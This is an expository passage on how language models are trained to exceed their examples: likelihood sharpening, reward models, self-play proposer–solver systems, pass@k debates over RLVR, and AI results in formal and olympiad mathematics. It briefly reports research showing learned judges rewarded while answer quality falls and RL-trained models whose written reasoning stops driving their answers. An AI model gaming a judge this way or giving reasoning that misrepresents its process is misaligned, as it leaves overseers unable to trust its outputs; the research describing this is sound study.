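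In the simplest version, the rating is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. Choosing the answer with the highest rating can select a different answer from choosing the most probable token at each step, as sampling at near-zero temperature does. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The model assigns 60% to the first opening but splits that equally between two continuations, so each complete solution has a probability of 30%. It assigns 40% to the second opening, which has only one continuation, so that complete solution has a probability of 40%. Choosing token by token leads to the first opening, although the most probable complete solution begins with the second.

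Finding the most probable answer can require an enormous search, whereas computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Huang and colleagues' practical method is to draw many answers and keep the most probable one. They show that any method restricted to drawing answers and reading off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with

E[1 / *π*(*y*\*|*x*)]

where *π*(*y*\*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to its own best answer *y*\* to question *x*. If that probability is one in a thousand, the model needs on the order of a thousand attempts. Deliberate exploration can get round this limit, but only when the model has a mathematical structure that the method can exploit.

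In experiments with 50 answers per question, keeping the most probable answer beat ordinary sampling at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task. It also often beat choosing the most probable token at each step. Further training on the selected answers made some of this gain permanent. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, improved its accuracy on competition mathematics by 19% over its pre-training-run baseline of choosing the most probable token at each step, but by only 2% on easier school problems. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best point during training.

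Drawing more answers sometimes made results worse. Short answers tend to have higher probabilities, so selecting by probability could favour answers that left out useful reasoning. Some models were also too weak at the task for their probabilities to reliably indicate which answers were better.

Sharpening works like the vote among chess players, and both fail when the most favoured answer is wrong. Sharpening could make a model better than the people it learned from if their knowledge is already in the model but rarely appears in a single attempt.

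### Why a learned judge can help

Developers often train a separate judge, called a reward model, on people's preferences between pairs of answers, then use its scores in reinforcement learning. They could also train the language model directly on the same preferences. Using a reward model usually works better, although Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both methods give the same result under ideal conditions.

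Researchers compared two ways of training a model to summarize online posts, using the same starting model, preference data and training algorithm. One model trained directly on the preference data. The other wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same data ranked them, and the model then trained on the best and worst. In one series of tests judged by GPT-4o, the second model's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the first's, regardless of how much of the preference data the researchers used.

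After testing several explanations, Swamy and colleagues favoured one based on the generation–verification gap. Writing a good summary is complicated, but recognising one may follow a fairly simple rule that the reward model can learn from limited data. Reinforcement learning then only has to find models that score well by that rule. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the model writing the summaries selected summaries about as well as a reward model of the same size as the writing model.

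If the explanation is right, the advantage should also vanish when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. When the researchers cut the summaries to two words, which made writing almost as easy as judging, the advantage shrank to at most about one percentage point. It disappeared when they scored summaries by their overlap with a particular human-written one. Judging was then as hard as writing, because a judge would need to know that text, and anyone who knew it could copy it.

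These are good tests of the idea, although they cover only one kind of task and fairly small models. They show how a model can gain more from human judgments than it would by training on them directly, but those judgments still determine what counts as good.

### Models that set their own problems

Training with a verifier requires problems, and people have written a limited number of them. In proposer–solver systems, a model writes the problems as well. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model in both roles. The verifier was a program that runs Python code.

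Each task involves a program, an input and the output the program produces, and the model has to work out one of the three from the others. It may predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Running the code shows whether the proposed task is valid and whether the solution is right, so neither check relies on the model's own judgment.

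The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the share *s* of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or 1

If the solver attempts each task eight times, the proposer earns 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.125 for one solved seven times. It earns nothing for impossible tasks or tasks solved every time. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder tasks to keep its reward, much as an opponent in self-play improves with the player.

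Zhao and colleagues' models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 percentage points on tests of reasoning. Although the models practised only on code, two 7-billion-parameter versions gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, compared with an average of 0.65 points for other code models trained by reinforcement learning. The "zero" in the method's name, Absolute Zero, means that people supplied none of the practice tasks, but the models had already learned from human text and code. The comparisons were with other small models, so they don't show that the method can surpass people.

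*Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a similar system for agents that answer questions by searching. Its proposer writes questions that need different numbers of steps, and a search engine replaces the code runner. R-Zero (2025) also has a proposer and a solver, but it has no external check and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. That answer is more likely to be wrong on harder questions, so the training data becomes less reliable as the proposer makes the questions harder. Running code avoids this problem but limits training to tasks whose answers code can check.

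### Tasks with no exact check

Exact checks apply to fewer problems than the successes in mathematics suggest. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025), a paper from the company Superficial Labs, cites an analysis in which only 60.3% of mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that fixed rules could check. The share was 45.4% for complex questions from several fields.

In *SARL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried rewarding the form of a model's reasoning instead of checking its work. Their program groups the steps of a solution by kind, such as planning, calculation or correction, and links the kinds that follow one another. It gives a high score when the links form tight clusters and any kind can be reached from any other through only a few links. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on past problems from a mathematics competition and compared this reward with three others.

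| Reward used in training | Average score on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.5 |
| Matching the known correct answer | 71.7 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 71.1 |
| Being more certain of its answers | 71.5 |
| Structure of the reasoning | 72.2 |

Rewards based on known answers helped no more than rewards that contained no information about correctness. A likely reason is that the model could already solve many of these problems some of the time, so any reward that reinforced its better habits helped. This is sharpening, and it probably would not work on problems whose solutions lie outside the model's usual attempts. The result comes from one small model, and the differences among the four rewards are too small to rank them. Wang and colleagues report gains of 30% or more on open-ended tasks such as writing and planning, but a language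 model scored the answers.

Other groups train the judge too. *J-Zero* (2026) adds one to the proposer and solver, and *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended text. Training against a learned judge makes false acceptances a worse problem. The earlier example assumed a fixed 5% rate, but training reinforces whatever the judge accepts, including the wrong answers it is worst at detecting. Ball cites research showing that a learned judge's scores can keep rising while the quality of the answers falls.

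The Chinese company DeepSeek reduced this problem for proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. According to Ball, its DeepSeekMath-V2 used a verifier trained to apply explicit criteria and name the faults in a proof as well as score it. A further check looked for faults that the verifier had invented. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, a competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. This is strong evidence that a learned verifier can help a model outperform the best competitors, at least where experts can agree on whether an argument is valid. Experts have no such agreement about essays or business plans, so a judge trained on people's opinions of them can be checked only against those opinions.

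## Does reinforcement learning take language models beyond their base model?

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, it learns mainly from its own attempts. This training might teach it to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make it give its best answers more often. Researchers have argued about which of these happens since 2025, mostly based on experiments with small open models.

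### Learning from a group of attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. DeepSeek drew wide attention to the method in January 2025 with R1-Zero, which it made by applying RLVR to a base model without first training it on example solutions. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that R1-Zero did remarkably well on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. But its solutions were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek gave R1, its main reasoning model, some example solutions to imitate before the reinforcement learning.

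Many open projects use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) or a variant of it. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then computes an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

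The program makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training with groups of 16, for which the formula gives these values:

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
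| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

If only one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds, training strongly reinforces that attempt. But if all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and point out that the problems a model most needs to learn from are the most likely to give it no signal. Other terms in the update, such as a KL penalty for departing from the base model, may still change the weights, but they contain no information about how to solve the problem.

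### Counting what a model can reach

Researchers measure a model's reach with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a certain problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a base model finds the solution once in 1,000 attempts on average.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
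|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 256 | 23% |
| 1,024 | 64% |

A researcher who samples 1,024 answers will probably conclude that the model can solve this problem. A training program that samples 16 will nearly always get only failures, so it will rarely have a success to reinforce. On average, it would have to return to the problem about 63 times to get one.

The limit can change, however. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on easier ones can improve its chances on harder ones. If such practice raised the success rate on a hard problem from 0.1% to 1%, a group of 16 attempts would contain at least one success about 15% of the time, and the model could start learning from that problem directly.

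### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion, along with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024. They also tested models on programming and questions about images, using starting models that already had some training in following instructions.

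The trained models scored higher at small *k*, but the base models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9% higher than its trained counterpart at *k* = 128. On AIME 2024, one pair of trained models scored nearly 30% higher than their base models at small *k* but lower at large *k*.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it at several stages.

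| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH test, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement in single attempts came early, while most of the loss at 256 attempts on Omni-MATH came later. On MATH500, the differences at 256 attempts are only a few of the 500 questions.

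A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On the school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6 questions, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole result, although the AIME sample is very small. The programming results also support their conclusion, because a guessed program rarely passes a full set of tests.

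They conclude more broadly that all the reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models, though "nearly all" would fit the evidence better. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed. The researchers also found that the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

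### Why the range narrows

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and kept improving. Yue and colleagues argue that language models behave differently because there are far too many possible texts for random exploration to find a correct solution. A language model needs its base training to produce anything a verifier would accept, but that training also keeps its attempts close to what it already tends to write. Attempts that stray further usually turn into nonsense and earn no reward.

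That explains why the range doesn't grow, but not why it shrinks. Cai and colleagues suggest that training concentrates probability on the most common successful approaches, so a rare approach that solves a few hard problems may disappear. Raising the sampling temperature should bring back some of the variety. Yue and colleagues raised it until the trained model's output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained lower than the base model's, so loss of variety accounts for only part of the narrowing.

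By contrast, a version of Qwen trained to imitate solutions by R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every *k* tested. This makes sense because R1's solutions contained methods that the base model rarely or never used, whereas a reward can only select among the attempts a model makes.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, studied the model's weights instead. Every ten training steps, they replaced the change in each weight matrix with its simplest approximation, a rank-one matrix. Accuracy on new arithmetic puzzles hardly fell. They take this as a sign that RLVR mainly makes sampling more efficient. This evidence is indirect at best, because a mathematically simple change to a network could still produce new behaviour.

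### Longer and broader training

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA responded to the pessimistic results with ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning. They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and concentrated on mathematics, where base models were already well trained. ProRL trains on a wider range of tasks. It includes a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model, so the penalty does not keep the model close to its starting point for the whole run.

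Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested ProRL's models more closely. Four members of the team had also worked on ProRL. They gave the starting model and the trained model the same 3,404 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts per question, and counted the questions that each solved at least once. The second version of ProRL's model produced these results:

| Solved by | Questions |
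|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

Some of these changes must be luck, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may or may not solve it in a given test. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and 175 losses against 48 gains is far too uneven for that. Losses also outnumbered gains in the other models that Wu and colleagues tested, though sometimes by so little that chance could explain the difference. For example, one model with 14 billion parameters gained 16 questions and lost 23.

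The results on individual tasks varied more than the totals suggest.

| Task | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93% | 83% |

On three other puzzle tasks, including another form of graph colouring, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. Of the 48 questions that only the trained model solved, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits Liu and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning adds more where the base model had less training. But only the starting model solved another 113 non-mathematical questions, so the range of questions solved narrowed overall. ProRL's starting model was also not strictly a base model, because it had already been trained to imitate R1's solutions.

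Wu and colleagues also trained one Qwen model by RLVR and another by imitation on the same problems. On the Minerva benchmark, the RLVR model solved 41% of problems with one attempt, compared with 36% for the imitation model. With 256 attempts per problem, the imitation model solved 67% and the RLVR model 55%. Imitation achieved wider coverage from the same problems, so the narrowing comes from how RLVR uses them.

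### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen and colleagues object that pass@k overstates what base models can do, because it counts correct answers reached through faulty or incomplete reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which requires both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) to be correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by RLVR, using a smaller language model to judge the reasoning. The trained model scored higher on this measure at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

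They also offer a proof that rewarding answers alone tends to improve reasoning. Let *α* be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, *β* the chance that unsound reasoning does, and *c* the share of attempts with sound reasoning. With *σ* as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages in a large group are:

sound reasoning: (1 − *c*)(*α* − *β*) / *σ*

unsound reasoning: −*c*(*α* − *β*) / *σ*

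If *α* is greater than *β*, the first average is positive and the second is negative, so training favours sound reasoning. With *α* at 90%, *β* at 20% and *c* at 30%, the averages are about 1.0 and −0.43.

The proof works less well for problems at the edge of a model's ability. Suppose only one attempt in 1,000 reasons soundly, and unsound reasoning reaches the right answer 2% of the time. About 4% of the right answers then come from sound reasoning. If a small group of attempts contains one right answer, training on it will usually reinforce unsound reasoning, and it takes many groups for the average to favour sound reasoning. The proof also doesn't apply when *c* is zero, because the model then has no sound reasoning to reinforce. It shows how RLVR can make sound reasoning more common, which Yue and colleagues accept, but it doesn't show how a new method of reasoning would arise.

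The experimental result is the more serious challenge to Yue and colleagues, who found that the base model had produced sound solutions to most of the hard problems they checked by hand. Their checks were probably more accurate than the small model's judgments, but covered far fewer solutions. The small model could also have made systematic mistakes, such as marking down a base model's untidy style, although Wen and colleagues say that manual checks confirmed its reliability.

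Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, give a reason for caution about models' written reasoning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 puzzle tasks. To test whether the model relied on its reasoning, they cut the text short at different points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. To test whether the reasoning was informative, they asked another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Training made the answer less dependent on the reasoning in 19 tasks and made the reasoning less informative in 17. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without written reasoning improved just as much.

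Both measures rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Neither assesses whether the reasoning is correct, so the study does not directly contradict Wen and colleagues' result. But it shows that higher accuracy after RLVR need not come from improvements in written reasoning, at least in small models on puzzles they can learn to solve without it.

### Combining skills the model already has

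A model can fail to solve a problem because it lacks a necessary method, or because it has all the necessary methods but fails to combine them. Reinforcement learning is more likely to help with the second kind of failure, since the separate steps already occur in the model's output. Combining them in a new way could count as a new ability even if the base model could already do each step.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, found that models solved more mathematics problems within *k* attempts when the prompt broke each problem into sub-questions. They conclude that the models had the required knowledge but could not combine it without help. To supply such hints without a stronger teacher, they trained a copy of the model to write sub-questions, rewarding it when another model given those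 sub-questions solved the problem at least once. The main model then used the hints on problems it usually failed, and learned to reproduce its successful solutions without them.

Their method outperformed several alternatives on mathematics benchmarks. If a model trained this way also solved problems that its base model missed in thousands of unaided attempts, that would be good evidence that reward alone can extend the range of problems a model can solve, because the only outside information would be the correct answers. The higher pass@k with hints in the prompt doesn't establish this, because it measures only what the model can do with help.

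Outsiders rarely know exactly what published base models saw in pre-training, so some researchers control the pre-training as well. Cai and colleagues cite two such studies. In *Echo Chamber*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviours from earlier training. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue emphasised practice at the edge of a model's competence, on problems that are hard for it but not hopeless. This fits the arithmetic of groups, because a group of answers is most likely to include both right and wrong ones when the model succeeds half the time, and almost never does when success is very rare.

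### Help with problems that the model always fails

An experiment with Q, a programming language for financial databases, shows how much the results of reinforcement learning depend on the starting model. Little public code is written in Q, and it evaluates expressions from right to left. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) started with a model that had some extra pre-training on Q but solved none of the test problems. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of its programs with valid syntax from 3% to 89%, but the trained model solved only 5% of the problems.

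The researchers then began training with two worked examples in front of half the prompts and gradually reduced that share to zero. After this training, the model solved 26.3% of the problems without examples in the test prompts. The examples had made early successes more common, and reinforcement learning could build on those successes. These scores are for single attempts, so they don't measure how much the range of problems the model could solve in many attempts (large *k*) had grown.

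Cai and colleagues directly targeted the range of problems a model can solve. For each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they repeated a procedure three times. They first sampled 256 attempts at each training problem to find those the model solved rarely or never. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the smaller model learned to imitate them. Ordinary GRPO then continued on problems selected to suit the model's new level.

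Averaged over the five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, 538 test problems went unsolved in 256 attempts before training. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before.

This reverses the pattern that Wu and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that reward alone was enough. The solutions came from a stronger teacher, and even a few could have introduced methods that the smaller models lacked. Cai and colleagues did not report a comparison with models that imitated the solutions without later reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning.

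The baseline scores also look surprisingly low. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on its own reasoning model's solutions, solved no AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 17% within 256 attempts. Yet Wen and colleagues considered the same model good enough to judge other models' mathematical reasoning. The test conditions may therefore have lowered its score. If so, some of the gain could come from learning to cope with those conditions.

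A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%. Their result is good evidence that a little outside help can make rare solutions practical to find, but weaker evidence that the models gained abilities they had entirely lacked.

### What small open models can show

Wen and colleagues note that most RLVR studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters because the training is expensive. Small open models are useful for this question because anyone can sample from them thousands of times before and after training. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison when a company does not release its base model.

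Even a frontier model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from a group in which every attempt failed. But a stronger base model fails completely on fewer problems, and a company with more computing power can sample larger groups. In the earlier example, groups of 1,024 would contain the rare solution 64% of the time instead of 1.6%. Yue and colleagues found that increasing the group size from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k, though the base model still scored higher at large *k*. They left open whether much larger training runs would change the result.

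The models Yue and colleagues tested also answered each problem in a single turn. They think that a model that can act, see the result and try again might gain experience that its base training did not provide. For example, a programming agent that runs its code and reads the error messages receives information that was not in its weights. The experiments with small models therefore show that common RLVR methods can narrow a model's range, but they cannot establish a limit on what frontier training can achieve.

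### The base model's limit is not the human limit

Even if reinforcement learning never took a model beyond its base model, the model could still surpass the best humans. The base model's limit is what it can produce in a practical number of attempts, and that limit need not match the best that humans can do.

Suppose the best human expert solves 60% of a set of hard problems, and a base model has a 1% chance of solving each one per attempt. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve about 92% of them at least once. If RLVR raised its single-attempt success rate to 70%, the model would beat the expert even if it solved no problem that the base model couldn't. Yue and colleagues' results leave a lot of room for this kind of improvement. On Omni-MATH, their trained models' single-attempt scores were still more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts.

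A model can also surpass its base model without surpassing the best humans. Cai and colleagues' models solved problems that their base models had missed, but these were mostly competition problems that people had already solved.

Making a model more reliable would not be enough to solve a problem that nobody has solved, unless the base model produces the solution often enough for training to find it. If the base model succeeds once in a million attempts, about one in 60,000 groups of 16 attempts would contain the solution, and the verifier would have to reject nearly all of the wrong answers. A model could get closer by learning from easier problems first, or by combining methods it already uses separately.

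A reliable verifier can also change which model is more useful. Someone with a proof checker doesn't need the first attempt to be right, because the checker can find one valid proof among 1,000 attempts. If they can run the extra attempts, the base model's wider range may be more useful to them than the trained model's reliability. On the leg-counting task, ProRL was seven times as likely to succeed on the first attempt, but a user with a checker and 1,024 attempts would have done better with the model ProRL started from.

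## How did AI mathematics move past human examples?

Software can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, much as the rules of Go determine who has won a game. An AI system can therefore learn from proofs that no person has written. Since 2024, AI systems have gone from solving school contest problems to solving ones that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, though not all of these systems relied on formal proofs.

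| System | Supplied by people | Generated by the system | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry (2024) | Rules of geometric deduction | About 100 million theorems with proofs | A deduction program |
| AlphaProof (2024) | About a million problems in ordinary language | Lean versions of the problems, and proofs | Lean |
| Language models at the 2025 Olympiad | Training text and contest problems | Proofs in ordinary language | Human graders |
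| AlphaEvolve (2025) | A starting program and a way to score it | Better programs | The scoring program |
| OpenAI's unreleased model (2026) | 4,000 research problems | More than 700 papers | Lean, for 127 of the solved problems |
| Claude with Levent Alpöge (2026) | The problem and the general approach | Many of the technical steps | Lean |

### Theorems from random diagrams

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Its deduction engine applies fixed rules to the facts in a problem until it reaches the goal or has nothing left to deduce. The engine can't finish a proof on its own when the proof needs an auxiliary construction, a point or line that the problem doesn't mention.

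Suppose triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. One proof adds the midpoint M of BC and joins it to A. Triangles ABM and ACM then have three matching pairs of sides, so their angles match too. Nothing in the problem indicates that M is the point to add, and there are infinitely many others. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests a point, and the deduction engine tries the proof again.

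People have written too few formal geometry proofs to train such a model, so the developers generated their own. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) outlines the method. A program draws a random diagram, and the engine deduces everything it can from it. The program then picks one conclusion and traces it back to the smallest set of facts needed to prove it. If the proof uses an object that the theorem can be stated without, that object becomes an auxiliary construction. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a similar system, in which the training program removes these constructions from the problem and the model learns to recover them.

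AlphaGeometry still learns by imitation, but its examples come from a program that makes only valid deductions. It solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad problems. Its successor, AlphaGeometry2, trained on a larger and more varied set of artificial proofs and reached gold-medallist level in geometry (*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, 2025).

The language model may matter less than these results suggest. AlphaGeometry's developers reported that hand-written rules for adding points solved only 18 of the 30 problems. But *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) points out that those rules were rigid. One, for example, always added a certain midpoint when two others were present. A better rule favours points that lie on an additional line or circle. With that rule and some random points, a program without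 a neural network also reached gold-medal level. Fast deduction and good guesses about which points to add are therefore enough to reach that level in olympiad geometry, whether the guesses come from a person's rule or a trained model.

### Practising proofs in Lean

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, works on other branches of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, where a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from theorems already proved. Formal proofs are scarce here too, but people have written many problems in ordinary language. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a version of the language model Gemini translated about one million of these problems into about 80 million Lean statements.

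Many translations into Lean change a problem's meaning, but this does little harm in training. If a translation of "the product of two consecutive whole numbers is even" leaves out "consecutive", the resulting statement is false, and AlphaProof can still practise by disproving it with 1 × 3. Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement it was given, not whether that statement matches the original problem, so people translated the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand.

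AlphaProof learns roughly as AlphaZero does, with proof steps in place of moves and Lean in place of the rules of the game. The method is expert iteration with a verifier that almost never accepts a wrong answer.

Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind's Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* reports that when AlphaProof fails every attempt at a problem, it generates many variants of the problem and trains on those before returning to the original. For an inequality about any number of quantities, a variant might have only two quantities or add a simplifying assumption. Some variants will be easy enough to prove, and the steps that work there may carry over to the original. The system therefore keeps learning while it works on a contest problem, and what it learns need not resemble any human solution.

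AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) announced this as the first AI result at silver-medal level. Together the systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of gold, but they took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. According to Nature Asia (2025), the developers also acknowledged limits on other kinds of hard problems.

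### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

A year later, general language models did better without Lean. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad within the contest's time limits, writing its proofs in ordinary language. The Olympiad's graders gave Google DeepMind's solutions 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI claimed the same score, but its graders were three former medallists it had recruited. Five contestants got all 42 points, so neither model matched the best humans.

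In July 2025, a participant in an online discussion in the Lean community (2025) said that earlier groups had generated Lean data in bulk and trained on it, as AlphaZero did with Go. The participant said newer groups were teaching language models to write Lean, which let the models reason more like people while still checking individual steps. Most later results combine this kind of reasoning with the checking of individual steps in some form.

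People have to check proofs that aren't written in Lean. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the company's model's attempts at ten research-level problems set by specialists, and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Some students get the maximum score at an Olympiad, so a system can at best tie with them there. To show that it has gone further, it has to solve problems that people haven't.

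### Known answers and open problems

A model can evidently answer almost every hard question with a known answer and still fail on most open problems. Tier 4, the hardest section of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, contains research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best score was about 5% when Epoch, a research group, introduced the section in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The same month, Epoch tried Astra on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a fixed budget. It solved two, though a larger budget might have raised that number.

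Some open problems suit a search that scores candidate solutions instead of checking proofs. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, needs a starting program and a second program that scores the results. Language models propose changes to the first program, the second scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a method of multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best, which came from a method published in 1969. Unlike Lean, which either accepts a proof or doesn't, the scoring program can reward partial progress. A high score can show that a construction beats the old record but can't prove that no better one exists.

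A disproof can also be easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerned rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It held that polynomials could also reverse any such rule if a certain determinant was a nonzero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that the company's model Claude Fable 5 had found. Independent mathematicians have since verified it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

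The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reports that the mathematician Andrew Blumberg thinks the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", because there are a great many polynomials and machines can check more of them than people can. This is a fair point about how much insight the result required, but mathematicians have had computers for most of the conjecture's history, and nobody had found the counterexample by checking polynomials with them.

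OpenAI's result on the unit-distance problem is harder to dismiss as mere search. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows as *n* to a power that approaches 1. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements in which the power stays above 1, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that the power can be 1.014. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the disproof as a by-product of evaluating an unreleased model.

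Nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a 19-page companion paper. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, called it "a milestone in AI mathematics", as quoted in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Within a week, other researchers had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. This is good evidence that the proof contained a useful technique that specialists had not already been using.

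### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written papers and claimed that they solved at least 372 long-standing problems (Quanta Magazine counts 377 results). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the average computation used was equivalent to about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. Most of the results came from a simple prompt, so people did little to guide the individual proofs.

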